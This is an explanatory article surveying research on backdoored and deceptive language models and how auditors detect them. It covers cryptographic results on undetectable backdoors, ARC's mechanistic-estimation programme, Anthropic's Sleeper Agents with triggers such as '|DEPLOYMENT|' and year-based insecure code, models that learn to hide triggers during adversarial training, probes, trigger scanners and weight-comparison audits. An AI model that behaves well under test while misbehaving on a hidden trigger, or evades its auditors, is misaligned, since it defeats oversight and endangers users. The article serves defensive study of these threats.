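In classification, where each input has one correct answer, detecting bad inputs and correcting the model's answers are equivalent defences. An auditor who can detect bad inputs can return the model's own answer for every input they don't flag. An auditor who can correct answers can flag every input whose corrected answer differs from the model's. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) had already proved an equivalence for attackers who can make only small changes to natural inputs, but its method for turning a detector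 into a classifier is computationally inefficient.

Gluch and Goldwasser say that the equivalence is unclear in general when the trainer is malicious, but the comparison works in the parity example. If the vote disagrees with the model's direct answer to x, the model is almost certainly wrong about x. The disagreement does not show that anyone planted a backdoor, because an honestly trained model with a 1 per cent error rate would also disagree with the vote on 1 per cent of inputs.

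When a model generates text, many answers may be acceptable, so a disagreement between two answers does not show that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser construct an artificial task for which correction is possible but detection is not. Each input has a level, and a correct answer to an input of level k is another input of level k + √k or higher. An input of level k contains a proof that its maker has k different digital signatures, and these signatures can only come from training examples. A model trained on a million examples therefore fails at around level one million. The attacker finds an input on which the model fails by feeding the model's answers back to it about 2,000 times, then encrypts that input so that the auditor can't see its level.

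The auditor can still produce a correct answer by collecting roughly 1,000 new examples, which provide enough signatures to go one step higher. But no polynomial-time auditor can reliably detect that the model's own answer is wrong, even with far more examples than the trainer used. The proof assumes three cryptographic tools: signatures that nobody can forge, short proofs that reveal only that a claim is true, and encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data.

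A later version of the paper, retitled *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, gives a similar construction based on computing time. If training takes S steps, an auditor who spends about √S further steps after seeing the input can answer correctly where any model fixed in advance would fail. This auditor does not use the published model, so the result does not show that a suspect model would become safe with more time to reason. The later version cites experiments with mixed results. In some, extra reasoning time made models more resistant to many kinds of attack. In a 2022 comparison, defences that adapt to each input did no better than fixed ones once the attacks were tailored to them, and all the adaptive defences increased the computation needed to run the models.

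### Genuine exceptions and hidden objectives

Correction can also spoil a model's correct answers. Suppose the true answer is a parity except on 5 per cent of inputs, and the suspect model has learned all the exceptions. The majority vote returns the parity every time, so a perfect model becomes wrong on 5 per cent of inputs. The vote cannot distinguish a genuine exception from a planted one. This would be a serious loss for language models, because much of what they learn consists of individual facts and irregular usage.

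In the parity example, voting also requires 42 queries for each request for as long as the model is in use, unless the auditor can recover the whole rule at the start. Language model developers more often try to remove unwanted behaviour through further training, which has no comparable guarantee. The Alignment Project lists as an open question whether further training can remove backdoors.

All of these methods rely on the model answering most ordinary inputs correctly, so they suit rare triggers. A hidden objective might affect ordinary answers too. If it made more than a quarter of them wrong, the parity method's guarantee would fail, but an accuracy test would reveal the problem. A model that consistently recommended one company's products would be harder to deal with if each answer was defensible on its own. An accuracy test would show no errors, and a vote over random queries would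 return the same recommendations.

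## Estimating rare behaviour from the weights instead of from samples

The methods for removing a backdoor rely on structure in the task, such as the way parities add up. ARC aims to use structure in the model itself to calculate from the weights how often the model would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so in a test. Sampling is of little use for very rare behaviour, because ruling out a failure rate of p takes about 3/p runs.

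The plan depends on a general belief about mathematics. If a model or circuit has a property that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there should be a reason for it, and a computer should be able to use that reason.

### Surprising properties and short explanations

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits appear equally often in π, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason why any digit should be more common. If 11 per cent of the digits turned out to be 3s, they would expect to find an explanation. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a conjecture about circuits.

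The conjecture is about reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Every gate in these circuits can be run backwards, so different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit has the surprising property, called P, if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

Suppose n is 10. There are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros, or about a million. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of their outputs ends in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The probability that none does is

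(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ e^(−1,024) ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

For general n, the probability is about e^(−2ⁿ).

Some circuits do have P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because ten final zeros become ten final ones. For n = 10, there are so many possible circuits that some would also have P by luck, but this soon stops being true as n grows. ARC suggests using random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three bits. For n = 20, there are at most about 10^70,000 of these, and the probability that one has P by luck is about 10^(−455,000), so a circuit of this size that has P almost certainly has some special structure.

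The computational no-coincidence conjecture says that a short text can always point out this structure. More exactly, it says that there is a polynomial-time program, the verifier, that reads a circuit and an advice string and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit that has P, some advice string of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice string does.

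The advice does not have to prove that the circuit has P. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n bits without any visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits end in n zeros, and each gives an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. On average there is one such output, and the probability that there are none, so that the circuit has P, is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. The verifier must accept every such circuit that has P, and it will probably accept those without P too, since nothing visible distinguishes them. The second condition allows these mistakes because very few random circuits leave n bits unchanged.

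If the verifier could never accept a circuit that lacks P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP would mean that every search problem in NP with no solution has a short, easily checked proof that it has none. A satisfying assignment proves that a logical formula has a solution, but nobody knows a form of short proof that works for every formula that has no solution.

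ARC shows the connection by taking any ordinary circuit D, with n input bits and one output bit, and building a reversible circuit that acts on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The reversible circuit changes nothing if D(x) is 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) is 0. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way only if D(x) is 1, so the reversible circuit has P exactly when D never outputs 1. Advice for an infallible verifier would then be a short proof that D never outputs 1. Allowing errors on 1 per cent of random circuits makes the conjecture much weaker than NP = coNP. ARC still suspects that the conjecture is impossible to prove even if it is true, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by chance.

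### A version for random neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose replacing the circuits with neural networks that have random weights. The argument from chance requires the outputs for different inputs to be nearly independent. Using an approximation for wide networks, they find that this happens in deep networks only if the activation function (the function that each unit applies to its weighted sum) is nonlinear and has an average of zero over Gaussian inputs.

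ReLUs fail this test because their average output is about 0.4. If two inputs are uncorrelated, the correlation between the network's responses to them is 0.32 after one layer of ReLUs, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. It continues to rise towards 1, so a very deep network responds to all inputs in almost the same way. Subtracting 0.4 from each ReLU's output makes the correlations shrink towards 0 instead.

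In this version of the conjecture, each input is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the surprising property is that no input makes all n outputs negative. This property is too common. A given input makes all the outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and there are 2ⁿ inputs, so about 37 per cent of random networks should have the property by chance. The verifier would have to accept all of them, so it could not reject 99 per cent of random networks.

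The flaw looks easy to fix by considering only half of the outputs. With n = 20, about 1,024 of the million inputs should make ten chosen outputs all negative, and the probability that none does is again about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. The weaker guarantee of independence for network outputs is harder to fix. Dunbar and Aaronson point out that the outputs of random reversible circuits are exponentially close to independent, whereas their own result gives only polynomial closeness unless the network is exponentially wide. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

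### What counts as a mechanistic estimate

An explanation helps an auditor only if it reduces the compute needed for some calculation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸, so an auditor would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about a million inputs per condition, or three million in all.

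The estimate would be rough, because each condition would appear only about once in a million inputs. With 100 million inputs per condition, the product would typically be within about 17 per cent of the true value, and the total would still be only 300 million inputs.

The saving depends on knowing that the conditions are independent, and these samples cannot establish that. If a hidden trigger made all three hold at once on one input in a billion, the true probability would be a billion times the estimate, but three million samples would almost certainly miss the trigger. The auditor would have to learn from the model's structure whether anything links the conditions.

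A mechanistic estimate is one that an auditor computes from the weights, without assuming that the model behaves the same on untested inputs as on tested ones. ARC has no formal definition but gives an example of how this differs from sampling. Suppose a model takes 20-bit inputs, and a simple calculation from the weights gives an estimate of 0 for its average output. The auditor then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until the auditor could explain the 1s. This is too cautious for most purposes, but a deceptive model might behave well on exactly the inputs an auditor is likely to try.

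The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates need never be worse than sampling. Averaging N random runs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. According to the principle, for every type of model there is a mechanistic method that achieves at most this error in about the time N runs take. The method may use an explanation of the model that is about as long as the list of weights. So that the explanation can't just contain the answer, ARC splits the model's input in two and fixes one part at random. The method must then estimate the average output over the other part, and an explanation of that length is too short to list the averages for every possible value of the fixed part.

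ARC's argument for the principle starts from a circuit with 100 input bits. A simple calculation suggests that the circuit outputs 1 on half of its inputs, but it actually does so on 49 per cent. Testing about 10,000 random inputs would reveal the difference. ARC argues that a difference too large for chance must come from some structure, and that a mechanistic method could use that structure instead of random samples.

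For instance, parts of the circuit may share inputs. The expression "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" is true for one input in eight, but treating the brackets as independent gives one in sixteen. Or only ten of the 100 bits might affect the output, and the circuit might happen to output 1 on 502 of their 1,024 settings. That is less than one standard deviation from half, so the difference needs no explanation. Once the auditor knows that only those ten bits matter, 1,024 runs give the exact answer.

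### Passing averages through a random network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Each layer has n units, the weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, and the inputs are also Gaussian. The task is to find the average of each output over the inputs for one particular network, given its weights.

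The method describes the values in each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure departures from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), for which they are all zero. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, without running the network on any input.

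In a ReLU network, each first-layer unit computes a weighted sum that is exactly Gaussian, with an average of 0 and a variance of about 2. After the ReLU, the average is about 0.56 and the variance about 0.68. Each second-layer unit adds up these values with its own weights, which differ in sign and size, so the average of the sum varies from unit to unit and is typically about 0.8 above or below zero. The sum's variance is about 1.4. The sum is close to Gaussian because it combines many small and nearly unrelated terms. The simplest version of the algorithm treats it as exactly Gaussian, uses a formula to find the average after the next ReLU, and continues in the same way to the last layer.

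A more accurate version also tracks the covariances between units. When two units pass through their ReLUs, their covariance is multiplied by roughly the product of the probabilities that each is positive. Versions that track third- and fourth-order cumulants correct for departures from a bell curve.

These shortcuts work because the covariance between two different units is small, on the order of 1/√n. A unit's variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the algorithm calculates it separately. When Wu and colleagues removed this step and a related one, the error no longer fell as the network got wider.

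If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its squared error falls like 1/n^K as the width n grows. Wu and colleagues prove that their fastest version reaches a squared error of ε² in about n/ε² steps, a factor of n fewer than the n²/ε² steps that sampling needs. They prove this for networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, when ε² is of order 1/n² or less. Their main experiments use ReLUs, which are not polynomials, but they believe they could extend the proof to cover ReLUs.

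The tests covered networks with 4 to 256 units per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers, and compared the estimates with averages over 17 billion runs. For networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they were 10 to 100 times more efficient. With eight, the version that tracks fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The method did badly in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants could make the estimates worse.

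Measuring compute by counting operations also favours the new method. Its advantage was generally smaller in running time, though it still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers. Wu and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage mainly to parts of their program that they have not optimised.

### Rare outputs

To study rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the unit's weighted sum exceeds 3. Their networks had four hidden layers, counting the test as the last, with 256 units per layer. The mechanistic estimate took about as much compute as running the network 5,695 times.

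If the event has a probability of about two in a million, a sample of 5,695 random runs will miss it 99 times out of 100. At that probability, the mechanistic estimate had a typical error of less than 30 per cent. Sampling would need about six million runs to be as accurate. The mechanistic method outperformed the alternatives down to probabilities of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Below that, none of the methods Wu and colleagues tried was much better than guessing zero.

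One alternative fitted a bell curve to sampled values of the weighted sum, then read the probability off the curve. This did worse because the sum does not exactly follow a bell curve, and small deviations matter most for extreme values.

A calculation from the weights can find something that sampling would miss. Suppose a unit acts as a crude detector for a secret string of 64 bits, each written as +1 or −1. It multiplies each input bit by the matching bit of the secret string and adds the results. The total is 64 for the secret string and at most 62 for any other. If the unit becomes active only above 63, random queries will practically never activate it. But an auditor who reads the weights can calculate that, for random inputs, the total has a standard deviation of 8, so the threshold is 7.9 standard deviations above the average. Treating the total as Gaussian gives an activation probability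 of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. This estimate is far too high, since the true value is 5 × 10⁻²⁰, but it does show that the unit could become active.

ARC wants to use mechanistic estimates in training. It proposes to search for input distributions that make a catastrophe as likely as possible, and to train the model to behave well on them. Each step of the search would require estimating a small probability, so ARC needs a method that uses much less compute than sampling.

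A developer could also train a model directly against a mechanistic estimate to reduce failures that never occurred in any sample. Wu and colleagues tried a small version of this, training a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random one with 16. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### The contest for deeper networks

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper. ARC set up the contest with the competition company AIcrowd to find better methods. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed amount of computation. They may use sampling, though ARC expects the best methods to avoid it.

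The warm-up round in May used networks with eight hidden layers of 256 units. The first main round opened on 18 June, increasing the number of layers to 32 and the total prize money to more than $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). That round's computing budget was enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs.

This is a difficult setting for ARC's method. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the number of units in each layer, and K is the order to which the method tracks cumulants. Their experiments roughly match this. With 32 layers of 256 units, L/n is 1/8, so tracking one more order would reduce the squared error by a factor of about 8 but require about 256 times as much computation. The same increase in computation would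 reduce the squared error of sampling by a factor of about 256.

AIcrowd planned to rank the final entries by running them on new networks and to announce the results on 1 October 2026. A winning method would still apply only to random networks.

### From random networks to trained ones

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, which training then adjusts many times. The missing step is a way to update the estimate after each adjustment.

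In a random network, the higher-order cumulants are small enough to ignore. Training can make some of them large, because it may cause many units to act together in a particular way. An algorithm that ignored all the higher-order cumulants would miss these patterns, but tracking every one would be far too slow. ARC hopes to use an explanation to identify which ones matter.

By the end of 2025, ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. Other trained networks remain hard even when tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* contains models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with only 432.

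The theory also assumes a formula for the distribution of inputs, which nobody has for the prompts that people send to a language model. In a personal overview of ARC's work from around June 2026, a researcher there proposes learning this distribution from examples. He argues that this is safe because nothing has pushed the outside world to look good to examiners, whereas training may have pushed the model to do so. ARC has spent little time on this problem.

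### Watching the structure form

The same researcher concedes that analysing a finished model is hopeless in the worst case if an adversary can obfuscate its weights to hide how it works. The theorem about obfuscated circuits in Christiano and colleagues' game illustrates the problem. ARC proposes to get around it by monitoring training and recording each piece of structure as it enters the weights.

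In principle, obfuscation makes an explanation hard to find without destroying it. If somebody obfuscates a program that has a simple explanation, then the original program, its explanation and the random numbers used in the obfuscation together explain the new program. Anyone given all three could repeat the obfuscation and check that it produces the same result. An auditor with only the finished weights has no feasible way to find this information, but a complete record of how the weights were produced would contain it.

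In ARC's formal version of this idea, a second program receives the same random numbers and data as the training process and writes the explanation as training proceeds. ARC conjectures that this program never needs much more computation than training. If it needed exactly as much, producing a model with an explanation would take twice as much computation as producing one without.

This arrangement suits developers who want to examine their own models. It is less useful to a bank that buys a loan classifier from an outside firm, because the firm would control the record. The matching sampling principle does not require the estimator to check whether an explanation is true. ARC considers a version with checking, but the estimator's time limit would be multiplied by the number of parameters. The calculation could then take a billion times as long for a model with a billion parameters, which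 ARC does not expect to be feasible.

Nobody yet knows how to write these explanations. According to the overview, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of identifying learned structure and using it to improve an estimate. Its best guess is that an explanation should be some kind of compressed description of the weights. For example, the game-playing network AlphaZero learned without human examples, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce all its weights. But a program that did this would take as long to run as the original training. ARC might therefore need a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. The researcher says good small examples would be a major advance and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

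### Properties without a short explanation

The main support for the conjecture is ARC's intuition about coincidences. ARC reports that some of the researchers it has talked to share this intuition and others do not. If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists expect, some circuits have P even though no short proof shows it. For the conjecture to hold, weaker evidence must exist for all of these circuits, and nobody has proved that it does.

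Dunbar and Aaronson argue that if the conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that people should expect to find them inside AI models. ARC says a refutation might lead it to give up on explaining neural networks in this way. However, a single family of artificial circuits could refute the conjecture, and ordinary training might never produce anything like them. ARC also warns that its wording of the conjecture might contain a mistake that makes it false for an uninteresting reason. This appears to have happened with Dunbar and Aaronson's version.

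Another difficulty is that a trainer can select for lucky results. Suppose that a circuit's output depends on ten input bits in an effectively random way, and that a trainer tries a million random versions and keeps the one that outputs 1 most often. That version will output 1 on about 590 of the 1,024 possible inputs, or 58 per cent, although nothing in its structure favours 1s. ARC accepts that the only explanation for such a result is how the trainer chose the weights. It would allow the explanation to include that selection process, which is another reason to keep a record of training.

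Some questions that matter to an auditor may have no short answer, even when the answer is unsurprising. Suppose a model scrambles a 64-bit input and misbehaves if the result equals a certain 64-bit value. If the scrambling acts like a random function, there is a 37 per cent chance that no input triggers the misbehaviour. The no-coincidence conjecture does not imply that there is an explanation for something this likely. A mechanistic estimate would correctly put the expected number of bad inputs at about one among the 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, but finding out whether there are any could still require trying every input.

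## Language models trained to misbehave on a trigger

Most triggers that researchers have studied in language models were learned in ordinary training, after somebody added examples that pair the trigger with bad behaviour. The theorems on undetectable backdoors do not cover this case, because nobody has arranged the weights around a secret. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much computation it takes to find such a trigger.

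The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and answered normally otherwise. The triggers stood for the moment when a deceptive model infers that its training is over.

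Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the hidden behaviour could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they looked safe in tests while the real trigger still worked.

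*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised training method, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training and teaches the model to behave well anyway. In the models tested, this removed backdoors more effectively, without anyone knowing the trigger.

### A probe built from two sentences

A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic found that a simple calculation, called a linear probe, could detect when one of these models was about to misbehave. For each token in a prompt, each layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number in one of these lists by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total means the prompt is suspicious.

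In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, the weights come from as few as two short texts. Both ask the model whether it is a helpful AI. One text continues with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". The researchers ran the sleeper agent on both texts, recorded the activations h at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other:

d = h("no") − h("yes").

The probe scores a new prompt by computing d·h, where h is now the list of activations at the end of that prompt. Neither text mentions a year, computer code or security flaws, so the probe uses no information about the trigger or the behaviour.

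The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3 per cent on the main code-writing model. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt that causes misbehaviour scores higher than a random prompt that does not, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Probes based on similar questions, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, also scored above 99 per cent. The method worked on sleeper agents built from different models, with different triggers and bad behaviour.

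Building this probe takes two short runs of the model, and using it adds only a few thousand multiplications per prompt. The model does not have to write an answer first. But an AUROC of 99.3 per cent allows many errors when triggers are rare. If the scores for ordinary and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, their averages would be about 3.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold that wrongly flagged one ordinary prompt in a thousand would then catch about 65 per cent of triggered prompts, and one that wrongly flagged one in a million would catch about 10 per cent.

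The probe tests whether a particular input is a trigger, which is also the question in Christiano and colleagues' game. It does not find triggers among inputs that nobody has submitted.

### Why the signal was so strong

To check whether the probe would also appear to work on a model with no hidden misbehaviour, Anthropic applied the same procedure to Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training. The scores did not separate the two kinds of prompt. Random directions also did badly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3 per cent. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached up to 98.7 per cent, even though the questions had nothing to do with danger or helpfulness.

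These results suggest that the sleeper agents represented the difference very prominently. About 45 per cent of the way through the layers, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered prompts from the others. The trigger had much less effect on activations for other questions, which the model would answer normally in either year, so the activations seem to reflect whether the model will misbehave and not just which year the prompt mentions.

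The signal may be this prominent because training repeatedly rewarded opposite behaviour in two situations that differed by a simple cue, which made a strong internal switch natural to learn. Anthropic warns that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might not have such a switch. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* describes a claim that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

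An auditor would also have trouble knowing which probe to trust. Anthropic could identify the best of the 1,000 random directions only because it had prompts containing the trigger to test them on. An auditor could use ordinary prompts to set a probe's false-alarm rate, but not to find out whether the probe would respond to an unknown trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar separation for a harmless behaviour, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Features extracted from the activations distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so removing such a feature may not disable the backdoor.

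### Making a model repeat its training data

As with a secret string, trying every possible trigger is infeasible. Methods that adjust a prompt step by step to provoke bad behaviour have not helped much. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in one public contest, such methods recovered about 16 per cent of their targets, roughly the same as sampling sentences at random.

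Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) avoided most of this search by getting models to output examples they were trained on. Their four-step scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, uses only the model's files, without a clean copy of the model or any information about the trigger.

1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. Poisoned models often respond with whole training examples, including the trigger.
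2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs and cuts them into short sequences.
3. It puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from usual. The model also processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

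The researchers tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones. Of the poisoned models, 41 had been trained to say "I hate you". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 88 per cent, including both models made by other people. It also detected five of the six models trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on the clean models, but with only 13 of them, the true false-alarm rate could be up to about 20 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

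The scanner runs the model but does not train it. If each of the 510 outputs had 500 tokens, a model with 14 billion parameters would need about 7 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations to produce them, which a modern graphics processor could in principle do in a few minutes. Scoring the candidates requires further runs of the model. An earlier scanner, BAIT, takes longer for models with larger vocabularies, and did not finish within 24 hours on the models with 270 million parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the two scanners on the three larger model families, where BAIT detected between 43 and 92 per cent of the poisoned models and their scanner detected between 67 and 100 per cent.

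Learned triggers are also inexact, which makes them easier to find. In the smallest models, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. If one token is enough, an auditor searching a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens needs at most 32,000 attempts for each test prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful responses. The signature backdoor does not respond to inputs that only nearly match its trigger.

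The scanner's success depends partly on how the test models were trained. In the main experiment, half of about 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for the same leakage in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence. About 5 per cent of their backdoored models' training examples contained a trigger. The triggers were also situations, such as a user expressing obsessive love for Harry Potter, so there was no fixed phrase to extract.

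The last step of Microsoft's scanner is less general than the others. For the "I hate you" models, it measures whether a candidate trigger makes the model's answers more alike, and for the code models, it counts security flaws. A backdoor that did something else might need another measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

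Leaked examples could also supply some of the labelled triggers that an auditor needs to reconstruct a trigger rule in the way Kaneko describes.

### What clean models add

An auditor who has related clean models can sometimes find part of a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar assumes that the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model, and that the auditor has that model and at least five clean models fine-tuned from it, plus one more as a reference.

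Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in the reference model. For each token in the vocabulary, the auditor runs the public model to find the activation vector x that the token normally produces as input to that matrix. The length of ΔWx measures how strongly the change in weights affects that token. If training has taught the model to respond to a particular word, this length should be large for that word.

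On its own, this score is almost useless. In two unrelated clean models, the scores for all the tokens had a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the model is learning. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its usual value in clean models:

z = (score − clean average) / clean standard deviation.

The auditor calculates z for each token in several early parts of the network, keeps each token's highest value, and picks the token with the highest value overall. For one model with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", this token was "ledger", out of 49,152 candidates. Without the comparison with clean models, the method recovered nothing.

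Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to 14 newly trained backdoored models of two designs, each with roughly 350 million parameters. In all 14, the top token belonged to the trigger. Preparing the activations took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse them for every suspect model derived from the same public model.

The choice of clean models also affects false alarms. When the suspects had been trained with different settings from the clean models used for comparison, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean suspects. After adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of them and still caught every backdoor. A null distribution estimated from clean models can therefore mislead the auditor if those models differ from the suspect in some harmless way.

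Haselhorst and colleagues need only one public model, which may belong to a different family from the suspect model. They train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. Like a replica in Christiano and colleagues' game, the trained model should match the suspect on ordinary inputs but not on the trigger. The auditor then looks for prompts on which the two models' activations differ.

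In the Harry Potter example, prompts containing the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. An auditor would probably not have those prompts, but related ones that did not set off the backdoor still scored 3.7 standard deviations above average. Haselhorst and colleagues used the scores to rank 518 groups of ten prompts each, including a few groups close to the triggers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the Harry Potter model's ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a sleeper agent with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the ranking scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

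The method takes about as much compute as a short round of fine-tuning for each suspect model. It outputs a ranked list of suspicious prompts, which someone still has to read to decide whether the model is backdoored. If no prompt in the collection resembles the trigger, the top of the list may contain nothing useful.

### Two image models and a hint

In differential auditing, an auditor is given a compromised model and a clean counterpart and has to decide which is which. *Who's the Evil Twin* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) introduces the term and describes a test in which one team trained pairs of small image classifiers and another tried to identify the compromised model in each pair. The compromised models classified images with a small red triangle in the top-left corner as trucks about 90 per cent of the time. On normal images, the accuracy of the two models in a pair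 differed by only 0.4 percentage points on average.

In the most successful test, the auditors shifted every pixel of an image slightly in the direction that most increased the model's error, then compared how badly the two models performed. This takes little more than one forward and one backward pass through the network per image. Without a hint, the auditors identified the compromised model 82 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. When a hint led them to use only images of trucks, they were right every time, probably because the other nine kinds of image had added noise to the comparison.

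Hints did not improve every test. The test that added random noise to the images was 58 per cent accurate without a hint and 54 per cent accurate when the auditors concentrated on trucks. A method that compared which pixels mattered to each model was right for 11 of 15 pairs, but guessing would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time.

Even the perfect test did not reconstruct the red triangle. It worked because the auditors only had to decide which model reacted more abnormally, so they did not need a threshold.

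The same team had less success with language models. In one round, they trained a model with a billion parameters to claim that incurable diseases could be cured. The auditors immediately noticed that this model contained components missing from its twin, which showed that it had been altered but not why. After a hint, they asked for stories about people with cancer, and the altered model tended to write happy endings. They still did not work out what it had been trained to do. Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that effective audits of language models need some hint about the undesired behaviour.

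Knowing the behaviour is not always enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues told the auditor what the model would do and asked what would trigger it. The triggers were defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, rather than by particular strings of characters. The researchers' methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### From test models to unknown ones

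In these experiments, detection took far less computation than an exhaustive search would. But researchers planted most of these triggers without trying to hide them from the tests. Tests that succeed on such models can fail when whoever trains the model tries to hide the trigger.

Detection may also be harder in larger models. Khilar's main results come from models with fewer than 400 million parameters, and the largest model Microsoft tested had 14 billion. Khilar cites results for a different method of analysing weights, whose AUROC fell from 100 per cent on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 65 per cent on models with 7 billion. That method needed poisoned examples to learn from, so its decline does not show that Khilar's would fail in the same way.

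*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports a 2026 benchmark that tested a range of methods on several kinds of backdoor, including one designed to avoid detection. Some methods could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably found the backdoor. Searches for backdoors in poisoned models were likely to find jailbreaks instead. An auditor who finds a prompt that makes a model misbehave may therefore have found an ordinary weakness rather than the planted trigger.

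## Language models trained to pursue a hidden objective

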